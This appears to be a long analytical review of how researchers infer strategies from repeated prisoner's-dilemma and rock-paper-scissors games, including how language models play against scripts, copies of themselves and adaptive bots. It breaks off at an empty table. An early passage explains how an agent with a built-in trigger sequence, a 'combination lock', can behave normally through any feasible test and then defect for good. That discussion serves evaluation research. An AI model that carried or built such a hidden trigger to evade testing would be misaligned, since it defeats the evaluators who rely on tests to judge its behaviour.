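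A two-state strategy has ten entries: a move for each state, and the next state after each of the four possible outcomes in each state. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) reports that for both Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat, play can identify only six of the ten. This is probably because a player never defects in its cooperative state or cooperates in its defecting state, so the four entries for what follows those moves are never used. They matter only if the player sometimes fails to make its intended move, because they then determine what it does next.

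In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about such a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. He showed that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently on some longer series of inputs. To identify the machine, the experimenter therefore needs to know something beforehand, such as the largest number of states it could have.

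In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a method that efficiently identifies a finite machine if the learner can ask two kinds of question. In the first kind, the learner asks what the machine does after a given series of inputs. In the second, the learner asks whether its current description of the machine is correct and, if it isn't, requests a series of inputs on which it fails. A tester can answer the first kind by restarting the agent and playing the series. The tester can't answer the second kind, because nobody has a complete description of a language model's behavior to compare with. Angluin showed that testing randomly chosen series can replace the second kind, but then the learner knows only that the description is probably right for most series drawn in the same way, and it may still fail on a rare one.

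A combination lock is the standard example of such a failure. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes one that opens only after the inputs 0-1-1-0. Similarly, an agent in a repeated game could cooperate until the other player makes one exact series of moves, then defect for good. If the series were the lecture's four-move combination, a script that chose its moves by coin flip would trigger the defection after 18 rounds on average. With twenty moves, there are more than a million possible combinations, and 100 games of 100 coin flips would have less than a 1% chance of containing the right one. In any game without it, the agent is indistinguishable from Always Cooperate.

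An adaptive tester does no better against this lock. It uses the agent's responses to choose what to try next, and the agent responds to a series that is 95% right exactly as it does to one that is completely wrong. If the agent instead cooperated a little less after each correct move, the tester could find the combination one move at a time, in at most 40 tries. Whether adaptive search beats a fixed list therefore depends partly on whether the agent starts to behave differently before it fails.

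An agent is unlikely to acquire an arbitrary twenty-move lock by accident, though someone could build one in. Simpler locks are common. Grim Trigger has a lock that a single defection opens. The player from the first section who defects unless the other side cooperates in round 15 has a lock that only cooperation in that round can open.

### Choosing from a list of strategies

Researchers usually have far too little data to identify an unknown machine from scratch, so they start from a list of candidate strategies and ask which fit best. The most common technique, the *Strategy Frequency Estimation Method*, estimates what share of a population uses each candidate.

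For each player and each candidate strategy, the researcher counts the rounds in which the player did what the candidate would have done after the same history. The method allows for slips by assuming that players follow their strategy with probability *β* in each round. If a player's moves agree with a candidate in *m* of *n* rounds, the probability of those moves under that candidate is *β*ᵐ(1 − *β*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The researcher then estimates *β* and the share of players following each candidate by finding the values that make the whole set of records most probable. With *β* at 0.95, each additional round of disagreement makes a candidate 19 times less likely as an explanation of that player. Two candidates that prescribe the same move in every recorded round remain equally likely, so the data cannot determine how to divide the share between them.

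The result can depend heavily on the list of strategies considered. Romero and Rosokha describe two teams that analyzed the same set of games between people. One team used a list of deterministic strategies and estimated that 55% of the players used Tit-for-Tat. The other allowed randomness and estimated that 90% used a strategy called Semi-Grim. Semi-Grim cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. When only one player defected, it cooperates with the same probability whichever player that was, whereas Tit-for-Tat defects if it was the other player and cooperates if it was itself.

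To find out which kind of list to trust, Romero and Rosokha had 124 people build their own strategies. Each person used sliders to set a probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four outcomes, and a computer played these strategies against each other. About two thirds of the people included some randomness, and 30% built Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger or Always Defect exactly. Nobody built Semi-Grim, and only 10 people came within 25 percentage points of it. Yet when Romero and Rosokha estimated strategies from the moves alone, using the list that had favored Semi-Grim before, Semi-Grim came out as the most common strategy, at 35%.

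This happened because the games produced few histories that distinguish Semi-Grim from Tit-for-Tat. About 80% of rounds followed mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where the two strategies make the same moves. The remaining 20% followed a round in which only one player had defected, and there the method could adjust Semi-Grim's probability of cooperating to fit the data. This version of the method also ignored the opening round, so it could label strategies close to Grim Trigger, Tit-for-Tat and even Always Defect as Semi-Grim. The method did better with the list of strategies without randomness. It correctly identified the three most popular strategies, although it classified many people who played a randomized form of Tit-for-Tat as ordinary Tit-for-Tat players.

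Even the meaning of a label can change with the list of candidate strategies. One candidate was a flexible version of Grim Trigger, for which the method estimated the chance of cooperating after anything but mutual cooperation. When Romero and Rosokha removed a different candidate, that estimate fell from 24% to 2.5%. Only two people's strategies received the label both before and after the change.

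Adding more candidate strategies doesn't easily solve this problem. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which studies people playing repeated games with an AI opponent, uses only six, although others have listed 24, on the grounds that short games can't support so many. The paper estimates that 55.6% of people used Grim Trigger when they could exchange messages with the AI only before play. When they could send messages throughout, that share fell by 43 percentage points and 40.1% used Always Cooperate. These two strategies make identical moves until someone defects, so the estimated shift depends on the games in which someone did. If messages also made defection rarer, there would be fewer such games to estimate it from.

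Fontana and colleagues applied the method to games their language models played against random programs. For Llama2 and GPT3.5, the best-fitting strategy changed from Grim Trigger to Always Cooperate once the program cooperated more than about 60% of the time. For Llama3, it was Grim Trigger throughout. The paper concludes that in hostile conditions the models are more cooperative than people, who tend towards Always Defect. But against a program that cooperates half the time, Grim Trigger cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the other 98, so it differs from Always Defect only in about two opening moves.

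The change of label also suggests that Llama2 may have followed a rule that was not on the list, because an agent with a fixed rule does not switch rules when the odds of a random program change. It might have cooperated whenever at least seven of the program's last ten moves were cooperative, though this is only a guess. That rule would produce cooperation in about 5% of rounds against a 40% program, 38% against a 60% program and 88% against an 80% program, and Llama2's curve has a similar shape. A tester could check by presenting the same number of defections in different orders, which should not affect a rule that only counts them.

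### Trained classifiers

A newer approach is to train a neural network to recognize strategies. Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to study how language models respond to higher stakes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games, with prompts in five languages, three sizes of payoff, and instructions that gave each player a cooperative or a selfish personality. In each game a model played against a copy of itself, so the games yielded 3,600 individual records.

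The researchers trained their classifier on 10,000 artificial records of Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, each playing ten rounds against a random opponent. On similar artificial records, it scored 0.984 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. The score fell to 0.83 when they added a fifth strategy. Grim Trigger was not among the original four, so a model that played it would have received another strategy's label or none.

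A random opponent produces all four outcomes, which makes the strategies easy to tell apart. Games between language models often settle into constant cooperation or constant defection, where different strategies make the same moves. The 0.984 figure is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on those games. Of the 2,914 records that the researchers classified with high confidence, 24.4% fitted more than one strategy. In 202 of them, the players cooperated in almost every round, which fits Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift equally well.

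Huynh and colleagues counted such a record once for each strategy it matched, which gives the shares in the table's first row. The second row, calculated from the counts in the paper, leaves out all ambiguous records. The third row averages the results of a statistical model that the researchers fitted as a check. The model covers all 3,600 records and allows a player to switch strategies during a game.

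| Method of counting | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every strategy that fits | 29% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| Unambiguous records only | 41% | 26% | 10% | 23% |
| Model that allows switching | 46% | 35% | 9% | 10% |

The paper states that removing the ambiguous records changes the shares by only a couple of percentage points, but its own counts imply that Tit-for-Tat falls by 11 points and Always Cooperate rises by 12. Nearly three quarters of the records counted towards Tit-for-Tat also fitted another strategy. The paper's finding that almost half of the records show a conditional strategy depends on the first way of counting. The figure is about a third in the second row and about a fifth in the third.

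The gap is wider for three small open models tested in 30-round games. At the same three payoff sizes, Tit-for-Tat's share was 41% by the main method and between 0.5% and 2.5% using only fixed rules that gave each record a single label. Huynh and colleagues take the 41% figure as a sign that small models reciprocate by copying the other player's last move. The models may well do so, but unbroken cooperation is no evidence of copying, since a model might have cooperated whatever the other player did.

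The study's main finding is better supported, because the models' moves show directly whether they defect less. When the researchers raised the payoffs a hundredfold, the share of Always Defect among the three larger models fell from about 39% to 18% by the main method, and from 48% to 30% by the method that allows switching. The researchers would need games in which a cooperating model meets a defection to learn whether the remaining cooperation is conditional. A script with a few planned defections would have supplied them.

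## Do language models treat scripts and other language models alike?

Huynh and colleagues tested models only against copies of themselves, while many other tests use only scripts. In both cases, testers tend to describe a model with words such as "forgiving" or "exploitative", which seem to apply to any counterpart. To check whether such a description holds for both kinds of counterpart, researchers would have to run the same model against each and keep the results separate, which they seldom do.

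### Labels from games with random programs

A 2024 study by Fontana and colleagues shows how these labels arise, although the three models it tested are long out of date. The researchers had Meta's Llama2 and Llama3 and OpenAI's GPT3.5 play against random programs whose chance of cooperating ranged from 0 to 1. They prompted the models to get as many points as possible in the long run.

Llama2 almost never cooperated with programs that cooperated up to 40% of the time. Above 40%, its cooperation rose steeply, and fastest between 60% and 70%. GPT3.5's cooperation varied less, from 20% to 40% of rounds with programs that mostly defected to slightly short of full cooperation with Always Cooperate. Llama3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any program that sometimes defected, but in nearly every round with Always Cooperate.

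The paper describes Llama2 and GPT3.5 as forgiving and Llama3 as exploitative. A player gets a high "retaliatory" score if it tends to defect right after an unprovoked defection, and a low "forgiving" score if it keeps defecting when an opponent that had defected "sought forgiveness by cooperating". The scores measure how a player responds to its opponent's moves, but a random program cannot seek forgiveness, so their names suggest a relationship that could not exist in these games.

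Defection is the best reply to all of these programs, so the "exploitative" Llama3 came closest to doing what the prompt asked when it played programs that sometimes defected. It departed far from the prompt only against Always Cooperate, where it earned about 300 points and could have earned 500, although a player who wanted to exploit others would surely have exploited that program first.

Grim Trigger, the strategy that best fitted Llama3 in the paper's estimates, explains both results. Against a program that cooperates 90% of the time, Grim Trigger cooperates for ten rounds on average and then defects for the other 90. Against Always Cooperate, it never defects. Llama3 would therefore be better described as unforgiving than as exploitative. Two copies of an unforgiving model that plays Grim Trigger would cooperate with each other throughout, whereas two copies of an exploitative one would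 defect.

### Scripts and language models in the same tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested newer models against both programs and other language models. They ran seven tournaments, in which the language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of ten programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model, for 24 players in all. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, and then the high scorers gained copies and the low scorers lost them. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The prompt included this probability, the rules and the moves so far, but not who or what the model was playing.

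The seventh tournament consisted mostly of language models. It started with four copies each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku) and two programs, one random and one called Bayesian. Bayesian estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the most likely one, so it counts as an adaptive counterpart.

| Tournament | Google model cooperated | OpenAI model cooperated |
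|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player put back in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Mostly language models, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

The OpenAI model cooperated more than the Google model in all seven tournaments, including the one with few scripts. This is weak evidence that a ranking of models can hold when their counterparts change, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and the gap was about three percentage points in three of them. Claude 3 Haiku, at 95.8%, nearly tied with the OpenAI model in the only tournament it played.

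Google's model cooperated most in the last tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it plays "nice" when it realizes that its opponents are not simple automatons, but a simpler explanation is that its opponents were more cooperative. In the other tournaments, a third of the starting players were programs that defect without provocation within the first two rounds or choose at random. In the last one, only the random program was sure to play this way, and it fell from four copies to one after the first phase and had disappeared by the fourth. A model that merely returned cooperation for cooperation would also have cooperated more against these opponents, even if it could not tell a program from a language model.

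One can separate these explanations by comparing how the model responded to the same recent history in different tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated these responses, and they describe Gemini's in the last tournament as consistent with its behavior elsewhere. That fits the simpler explanation better.

The large gap in the 75% tournament has little to do with counterparts. Matches there lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, made before the models had seen their opponents act. When a game is that likely to end, defection is the best reply even to Grim Trigger. Google's model played accordingly, but OpenAI's did not. The two percentages also come from very different samples. The OpenAI model died out after two phases and about 120 moves, while the Google model multiplied until it made up 17 of the 24 players, so more than half of its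 matches were against copies of itself.

A smaller comparison shows how much an average can depend on the script. In the 10% tournament, the newer Google model cooperated in 79% of rounds with Win-Stay Lose-Shift and 70% with Grim Trigger. Neither script ever defects first, so in every match that broke down, the model must have started it. Win-Stay Lose-Shift can return to cooperation afterwards, but Grim Trigger can't, and a model that responds to defection with defection will then cooperate less. (With 20 matches against each script, some of the nine-point gap may be luck.)

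### Scripts that change halfway

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, a study from Microsoft, tried to test whether a model notices that its counterpart has changed, which none of these scripts does. Its main experiment matched language models with 240 known strategies, 20 times each. In a second experiment, the researchers switched the opponent's strategy mid-game. Such an opponent is still a script, because the switch comes at the same point whatever the agent does, but the agent has to learn something new to play well.

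The reported results are hard to use. The introduction says the model adapted more slowly than people, but a table shows that the best model took 3.7 rounds and the ten human participants took 5.4. The text also says people cooperated more than the model after the switch, while the table shows 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. Some of the payoffs look impossible as well. The table gives 4.25 points a round for a player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds, but under this study's scoring that player can earn at most 3.37, even if every defection earns 5.

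The measure of adaptation is also doubtful, because it counts the rounds until cooperation "recovers". When a cooperative opponent started defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly climbed back, which the paper interprets as a return to "a balanced response". But if the new opponent always defects, a model loses a point each time it cooperates, so one that recovered quickly would be playing badly. A better measure would count the rounds until the agent plays the best reply to the new script.

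The direction of the switch also matters. If Tit-for-Tat turns into Always Defect, a cooperating agent will see the change in the next round and lose one point for every further round in which it cooperates. If Always Defect turns into Tit-for-Tat, an agent that has settled into defection will see no change, because Tit-for-Tat copies its defections. To discover the switch, it would have to cooperate once while its opponent is still defecting, and lose one point. If it then keeps cooperating, it earns two extra points in each later round.

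### Mistaking Tit-for-Tat for a constant defector

The small reasoning model that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied made this mistake without any switch. It played 50 games against each of five scripts, with a prompt that mentioned a "fixed opponent" and a 70% chance of another round. Tirapongprasert ran the experiments and measured how likely the model was to name the right script and to choose the best action, before and after its written reasoning in a round.

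| Script | Names the right script: before → after reasoning | Chooses the best action: before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim Trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped against four of the scripts but halved the model's chance of choosing the best action against Tit-for-Tat. The problem grew as the games went on. The average probability the model gave to the correct answer, Tit-for-Tat, fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

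Two of the good results in the table overstate how well the model plays. Defection is the best reply to a random program, so a model that defects does well even if it doesn't recognize the program. Against Grim Trigger, defection is the best action in every round after the model's first defection, so a model that ends cooperation early can choose well from then on. The early defection is still a mistake, because with a 70% chance of another round, a player can expect 10 points from steady cooperation with Grim Trigger and about 7.3 from defecting at once.

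This model's results against scripts are weak evidence of how it would treat a copy of itself. If one copy defected a few times, the other would see those defections in its record of the game and have good reason to conclude that it faced a defector. The pair could end up in lasting mutual defection, although each would have cooperated with a partner it trusted. Or both might cooperate from the start and never discover that they could get stuck this way. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube name games between language models as a next step. Those games would also need a different prompt, since a model that believes its opponent is fixed has no reason to try to win it over.

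### The same four models against scripts and copies

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly compared how language models play against scripts and against copies of themselves. The paper is about how much simulation results depend on prompt details that researchers regard as unimportant. Four models played ten-round games against Tit-for-Tat, a random program, Always Cooperate, Always Defect and a copy with the same prompt, with 30 runs of each combination.

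The prompt gave the model a persona meant to maximize its long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behavior. The persona came in three formats with nearly the same words: ordinary prose, a bulleted list, and a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted version.

The table below shows how much each format change shifted the cooperation rate, in percentage points. The figure for the scripts is the average absolute change across all four.

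| Model | Prose or list: scripts | Prose or list: copy | Prose or table: scripts | Prose or table: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

In the first comparison, the change of format mattered far more against a copy than against the scripts for three of the models, which Ye and colleagues call amplification. For DeepSeek it mattered slightly less. In the second comparison, between prose and a table, the format mattered more against the scripts for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Testing GPT-5.2 only against a copy would have suggested that the choice between prose and a table doesn't matter, although it mattered enormously against the scripts.

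Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the game and how it laid out the record of past rounds. They made 48 comparisons across all the variations and all four models. The effect of wording was clearly larger against a copy in nine comparisons, clearly smaller in 15, and not clearly different in the other 24. Ten of the 15 came from Claude Haiku 4.5. So playing a copy does not generally enlarge the effects of wording, though it sometimes does so dramatically.

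These figures measure sensitivity to wording, not a disposition, so they don't establish whether GPT-5.2 is kinder to copies than to scripts. Ye and colleagues changed only one player's persona against a script but both players' personas against a copy, so some of the jump from 27 to 75 points may come from applying the change twice. They could test this by giving one copy the prose version and the other the bulleted one.

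The average difference reported between prose and table, 58.9 points across the four scripts, is odd for another reason. GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy in at least 97% of rounds in both versions, so it must have cooperated almost every time it saw a record of unbroken mutual cooperation. A player who keeps cooperating with Always Cooperate or Tit-for-Tat sees exactly that record, so the format should have made little difference against these two scripts. Even if it had changed nearly every move against the other two, the average over all four could hardly have exceeded 50 points.

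GPT-5.2 may therefore have responded to something besides the moves, such as the wording of the record, which in at least some of the games seems to have called a script "Opponent" and a copy "Other agent". Scoring could also explain the difference, because the researchers counted an answer as a defection if they could not interpret it after one retry. If one format produced more such answers against scripts, the model would have looked less cooperative than it was. The published averages are not enough to determine which explanation, if either, is right. If the wording caused the difference, a model can treat scripts and copies differently because of what the tester calls them.

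### How a copy can enlarge a small difference

Models can also cooperate at very different rates with scripts and copies while following the same rule. In an invented example, two agents look only at their counterpart's previous move, and both cooperate 95% of the time after it cooperates. After it defects, one agent cooperates 10% of the time and the other 2%. Against a coin-flip program, they cooperate in 52.5% and 48.5% of rounds, so a tester would need more than a thousand rounds with each agent to be reasonably sure that they differ.

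Now let each agent play a copy of itself. If both copies cooperate in a share *x* of rounds, each of them also meets cooperation in a share *x* of rounds. With *b* as the chance of cooperating after a defection, the long-run rate has to satisfy

*x* = 0.95*x* + *b*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *b* / (0.05 + *b*).

The figures are 67% for the first agent and 29% for the second, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 38. Both pairs break off cooperation equally often, but the second pair takes much longer to resume it. This difference doesn't show up with the coin-flip program because the program returns to cooperation by itself, whatever the agent does.

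A gap like this appears only after many rounds. If the agents start by cooperating, they average 85% and 81% cooperation over ten rounds with a copy, so a difference in forgiveness alone would not explain what Ye and colleagues saw. A difference in how reliably the agents keep cooperating could explain it. In a second invented example, both agents start by cooperating and cooperate 5% of the time after a defection. After cooperation, the steady agent always cooperates, while the unsteady one does so 75% of the time. The table gives their average cooperation over ten rounds.

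| Counterpart | Steady agent | Unsteady agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 100% | 77.5% | 22.5 |
| Always Defect | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Coin-flip program | 57.3% | 46.0% | 11.3 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 100% | 56.0% | 44.0 |
| A copy of itself | 100% | 43.7% | 56.3 |

The difference averages 19.4 points across the four scripts and is almost three times as large against a copy. GPT-5.2's figures, 27 and 75, have a similar ratio. Always Cooperate keeps cooperating when the unsteady agent defects. Tit-for-Tat defects in response to each defection, and the agent then usually defects again. A copy also responds to nearly every defection with another, and it adds new ones.

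Most of the increase already appears against Tit-for-Tat, a script defined by four numbers. The difference grows because the counterpart responds to defections, and it doesn't have to be a language model to do that. A tester who averaged the Tit-for-Tat result with the results from three scripts that ignore the agent would hide the best warning available. Both of these agents follow a fixed rule, so a tester who had measured their conditional responses against the coin-flip program could have calculated the result against a copy beforehand.

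This mechanism works only if the agent reciprocates. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's tests, whatever its opponent did, so it would behave much the same against a copy of itself. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its opponent defected. If two such models played each other, a defection by one would make the other slightly more likely to cooperate on its next move, so small differences would tend to shrink.

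### Predictions for models that have met only scripts

The nine most advanced models in Affonso's study played only against scripts, so his figures for them give testable predictions about how they would play each other. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with cooperation in at least 99% of games. After that, it cooperated 92.8% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated and 4.5% of the time when its opponent had just defected. If its later choices depended only on its opponent's previous move, two copies would cooperate in about 76% of rounds in a ten-round game.

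But the 92.8% covers both rounds after mutual cooperation and rounds after Opus alone had defected. If Opus nearly always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and most of the defections behind the lower figure came in the other rounds, two copies would cooperate almost all the time. To choose between these predictions, a tester needs separate figures for the two kinds of round.

The same caution applies to how the models ended their games. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final, tenth rounds, where defection can no longer be punished. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for this model, pursued for its own sake, though he adds that the model may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Opus could also have been treating the last round like any other, since its usual reciprocation would produce the same figure if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated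 in the ninth round. That is plausible, because the 13 scripts for the Prisoner's Dilemma included Always Defect, a random program, and one that always did the opposite of the model's last move.

Gemini 3 Pro clearly took the last round into account. It cooperated in more than 54% of rounds up to the ninth and never in the tenth. Against a script, a last-round defection has no further consequences, but a copy of Gemini 3 Pro could expect it and defect in round 9. How far this backward induction would go depends on how far ahead the model reasons about its counterpart, which no script in the study could test.

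Affonso's 16 other models, mostly smaller ones, did play scripts, copies of themselves and each other. When a cooperative model met one that defected, it cooperated less than usual, as expected of a model that reciprocates. His main results pool all these opponents, but he has published the complete data, so other researchers could rank the 16 models separately against scripts and against each other, then compare the rankings.

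## Does skill against fixed patterns predict play against an opponent that learns?

Researchers have tested the same language models at rock-paper-scissors against both fixed programs and programs that learn. Because the players choose simultaneously and one player's win is the other's loss, the game measures skill at prediction, not kindness.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability will on average win a third of the rounds, tie a third and lose a third, whatever the other player does. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes this as the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation. But a random player wins only a third of the rounds even against someone who always plays rock. To do better, a player has to find a pattern in the other's moves and act on it. The player's own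 moves then follow a pattern too, which a learning opponent can exploit but a fixed program can't.

### Bots with habits and bots that look for them

Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, tested people against both fixed patterns and opponents that learn. Each student played 300 rounds against a single bot. In one experiment, seven stable bots each followed a pattern 90% of the time and made one of the other two moves the rest of the time. In the other, eight adaptive bots each tallied some pattern in the student's moves, used the tally to predict the next move, and played the move that would beat the prediction.

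*Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) gives the results in detail. The simplest stable bots based each move on one previous move. One copied the student's last move, for example, and another played whatever would beat its own last move. Two harder bots changed their move differently depending on whether they had won, lost or tied. The hardest also took account of its previous change of move. The table compares these bots with the adaptive bots that looked for the same kinds of pattern in students.

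| What the next move depends on | Students' win rate against stable bots with this pattern | Result against adaptive bots that looked for it |
|---|---|---|
| One previous move | 59.1% to 66.5% (four bots) | 39 of 47 students came out ahead (two bots) |
| The last result as well | 41.3% and 39.7% (two bots) | About even (one bot) |
| The last result and the previous change of move | 34.1% (one bot) | 22 of 26 students lost (one bot) |

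A random player would win 33.3% of rounds against any of these bots, and a perfect player would win 90% against the stable ones. Students did well against simple patterns of both kinds and failed against the most complex ones. In the middle row, they barely exploited the two bots whose moves depended on the last result. They began to win only in the last 100 rounds, and reliably only after ties, so they had learned just part of each rule. Yet they avoided being exploited through the same kind of pattern in their own play. Perhaps a player can drop a habit without knowing exactly what it was, but has to know an opponent's habit to exploit it.

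Different students took part in the two experiments, so the results can't show whether a person who is good at beating stable bots is also good at beating adaptive ones.

### When the winning habit is the weakness

A player can step "upward" in every round by choosing the move that beats their own last one, as in rock, paper, scissors, rock. Against the bot that copies the player's last move, this strategy wins 90% of rounds, which is the highest possible win rate. Against the adaptive bot that tallies how players change their own moves, the same strategy loses every round from the third onwards, because by then the bot has recorded an upward step and predicts another.

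This weakness is clear from the record of the player's moves, but not from the win rate against the copying bot. A tester who wants to know how an agent will do against a learning opponent should therefore measure how predictable the agent's moves are.

Such measurements can closely predict results against an opponent that learns. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) used earlier games between pairs of people to estimate how heavily an opponent could have beaten those people by exploiting each of eight patterns. These estimates had a correlation of 0.958 with how heavily the eight adaptive bots had beaten the students. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a more detailed tally will usually find more pattern in a finished set of moves. But the bots had to predict each move in advance, and they played different people from those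 in the earlier games.

Habits can also change with the opponent. One adaptive bot tallied how students responded to its last move but not how they changed their own move from one round to the next. Students who faced this bot repeated the same kind of step more than students who faced a bot that tracked these steps. In Brockbank's simulations, a player who always made the same kind of step against the first bot won clearly more rounds than it lost in about 36% of games. In most of the rest it won and lost about equally often, but in roughly 10% of games it lost every round. The habit can therefore help, provided the player drops it when it fails.

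### Four language models against the same bots

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots. They compared the models with 411 people from Brockbank and Vul's experiments. The prompt in every round included the full history of the game.

| Player | Against stable bots | Against adaptive bots |
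|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | Won more than people overall, but were near chance against the hardest bot | Won more than people against every bot, but were only slightly above chance against the two most challenging |
| People | Well above chance against the simpler bots, near chance against the three hardest | Below chance against the two most challenging |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Above chance against the simpler bots, near chance against the three hardest | Below chance against the two most challenging |

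The three stronger models led against both the stable and the adaptive bots, so results against the stable bots did predict who would do better against the adaptive ones. They were a poor guide to how well anyone would do. The stronger models came close to the best possible win rate against simple stable bots, and got there sooner than people did. But against two of the adaptive bots, which were also simple programs, they won little more than a random player would have.

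The agreement in ranking is also unsurprising, because both halves require a player to find patterns in a long record. GPT-OSS 120B won less often against stable bots as the games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it has trouble with long records, which would hurt it against any opponent.

### Modelling habits and modelling one's own effect

To find out how people and models choose their moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Here, programs scored well if they were simple and accurately predicted a player's next move. The best simple programs for people and for the three stronger models all had two main parts: a table of how well each move had worked after each combination of the two players' last moves, and a model of the opponent's habits.

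The habit model was larger for the stronger language models. For people, it recorded only how often the opponent played each move. For the two Gemini models, it recorded how often each move followed each other move, and for GPT-5.1 it used the previous two moves. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to these larger habit models. It may also matter that the language models' programs learned from what unplayed moves would have earned as well as from the move played, while the program for people learned only from the move played. Wang and colleagues treat all the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide.

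In game theory, a *level-0* player doesn't model the opponent, a *level-1* player assumes the opponent is level-0, and a *level-2* player assumes the opponent is level-1. All the programs that Wang and colleagues found were level-1. They tracked what the opponent did, but not how the opponent was tracking them.

Level-1 play is enough against most stable bots. A table that includes both players' last moves can capture a bot that copies, because the bot responds to the same two moves in the same way in round 10 and in round 200. An adaptive bot may respond differently in round 200 because the player's own moves have changed its tally, and a level-1 player doesn't take that into account.

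For example, suppose a player has mostly stepped upward against the bot that tallies how players change their own moves. The bot predicts another upward step each time, so its own moves step upward too. In the latest round, the player chose paper and the bot chose scissors. The player has noticed the pattern in the bot's moves, expects rock next, and wins by playing paper again. The bot still predicts an upward step, from paper to scissors, so it plays rock a second time. The player, expecting the bot to move from rock to paper, plays scissors and loses. The bot's moves had stepped upward only because the player's did, so the pattern ended when the player repeated a move.

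A level-2 player would have played paper again, and could have kept winning that way until the tally held as many repeated moves as upward steps. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses recorded games against the same bot to study choices that lose value with use. Each time the player makes a given kind of step, the tally for that step grows, and the step's chance of winning the next round can only stay the same or fall. A player who kept the same tally as the bot and switched at the right moments could still win about five rounds in six.

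That figure also shows how limited these opponents are. They always learn the same way, so none of them would detect that a player had worked out its tally, though a person or another language model might. Eight bots are a small sample (one benchmark for this game uses 43 programs). The results therefore concern play against simple learners, and a strategic counterpart could be harder to beat.

Participants' expectations may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues write that participants knew the bots' strategies were fixed, a belief that would have misled anyone facing an adaptive bot. But according to Brockbank, the instructions said only that the opponent would be the same throughout. Participants could reasonably have taken this to mean that the opponent's strategy was fixed, or that they would face a single opponent who might still adapt.

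### Opponents that reason at different depths

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) varied the opponent's depth of reasoning. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, 184 people each played 40 rounds against a level-0, a level-1 and a level-2 algorithm, believing they faced a real person. GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model played the same opponents. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people.

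This seems to conflict with the level-1 programs that Wang and colleagues found for all their models, including the closely related GPT-5.1. But Wang and colleagues fitted one program to each model's games against all 15 bots and favoured simple programs, so they could have missed deeper reasoning that appeared only against some opponents. The two studies also used different algorithms as opponents.

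Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that took into account how its choices would influence the employee's. In one condition, the model had to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
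|---|---|---|---|
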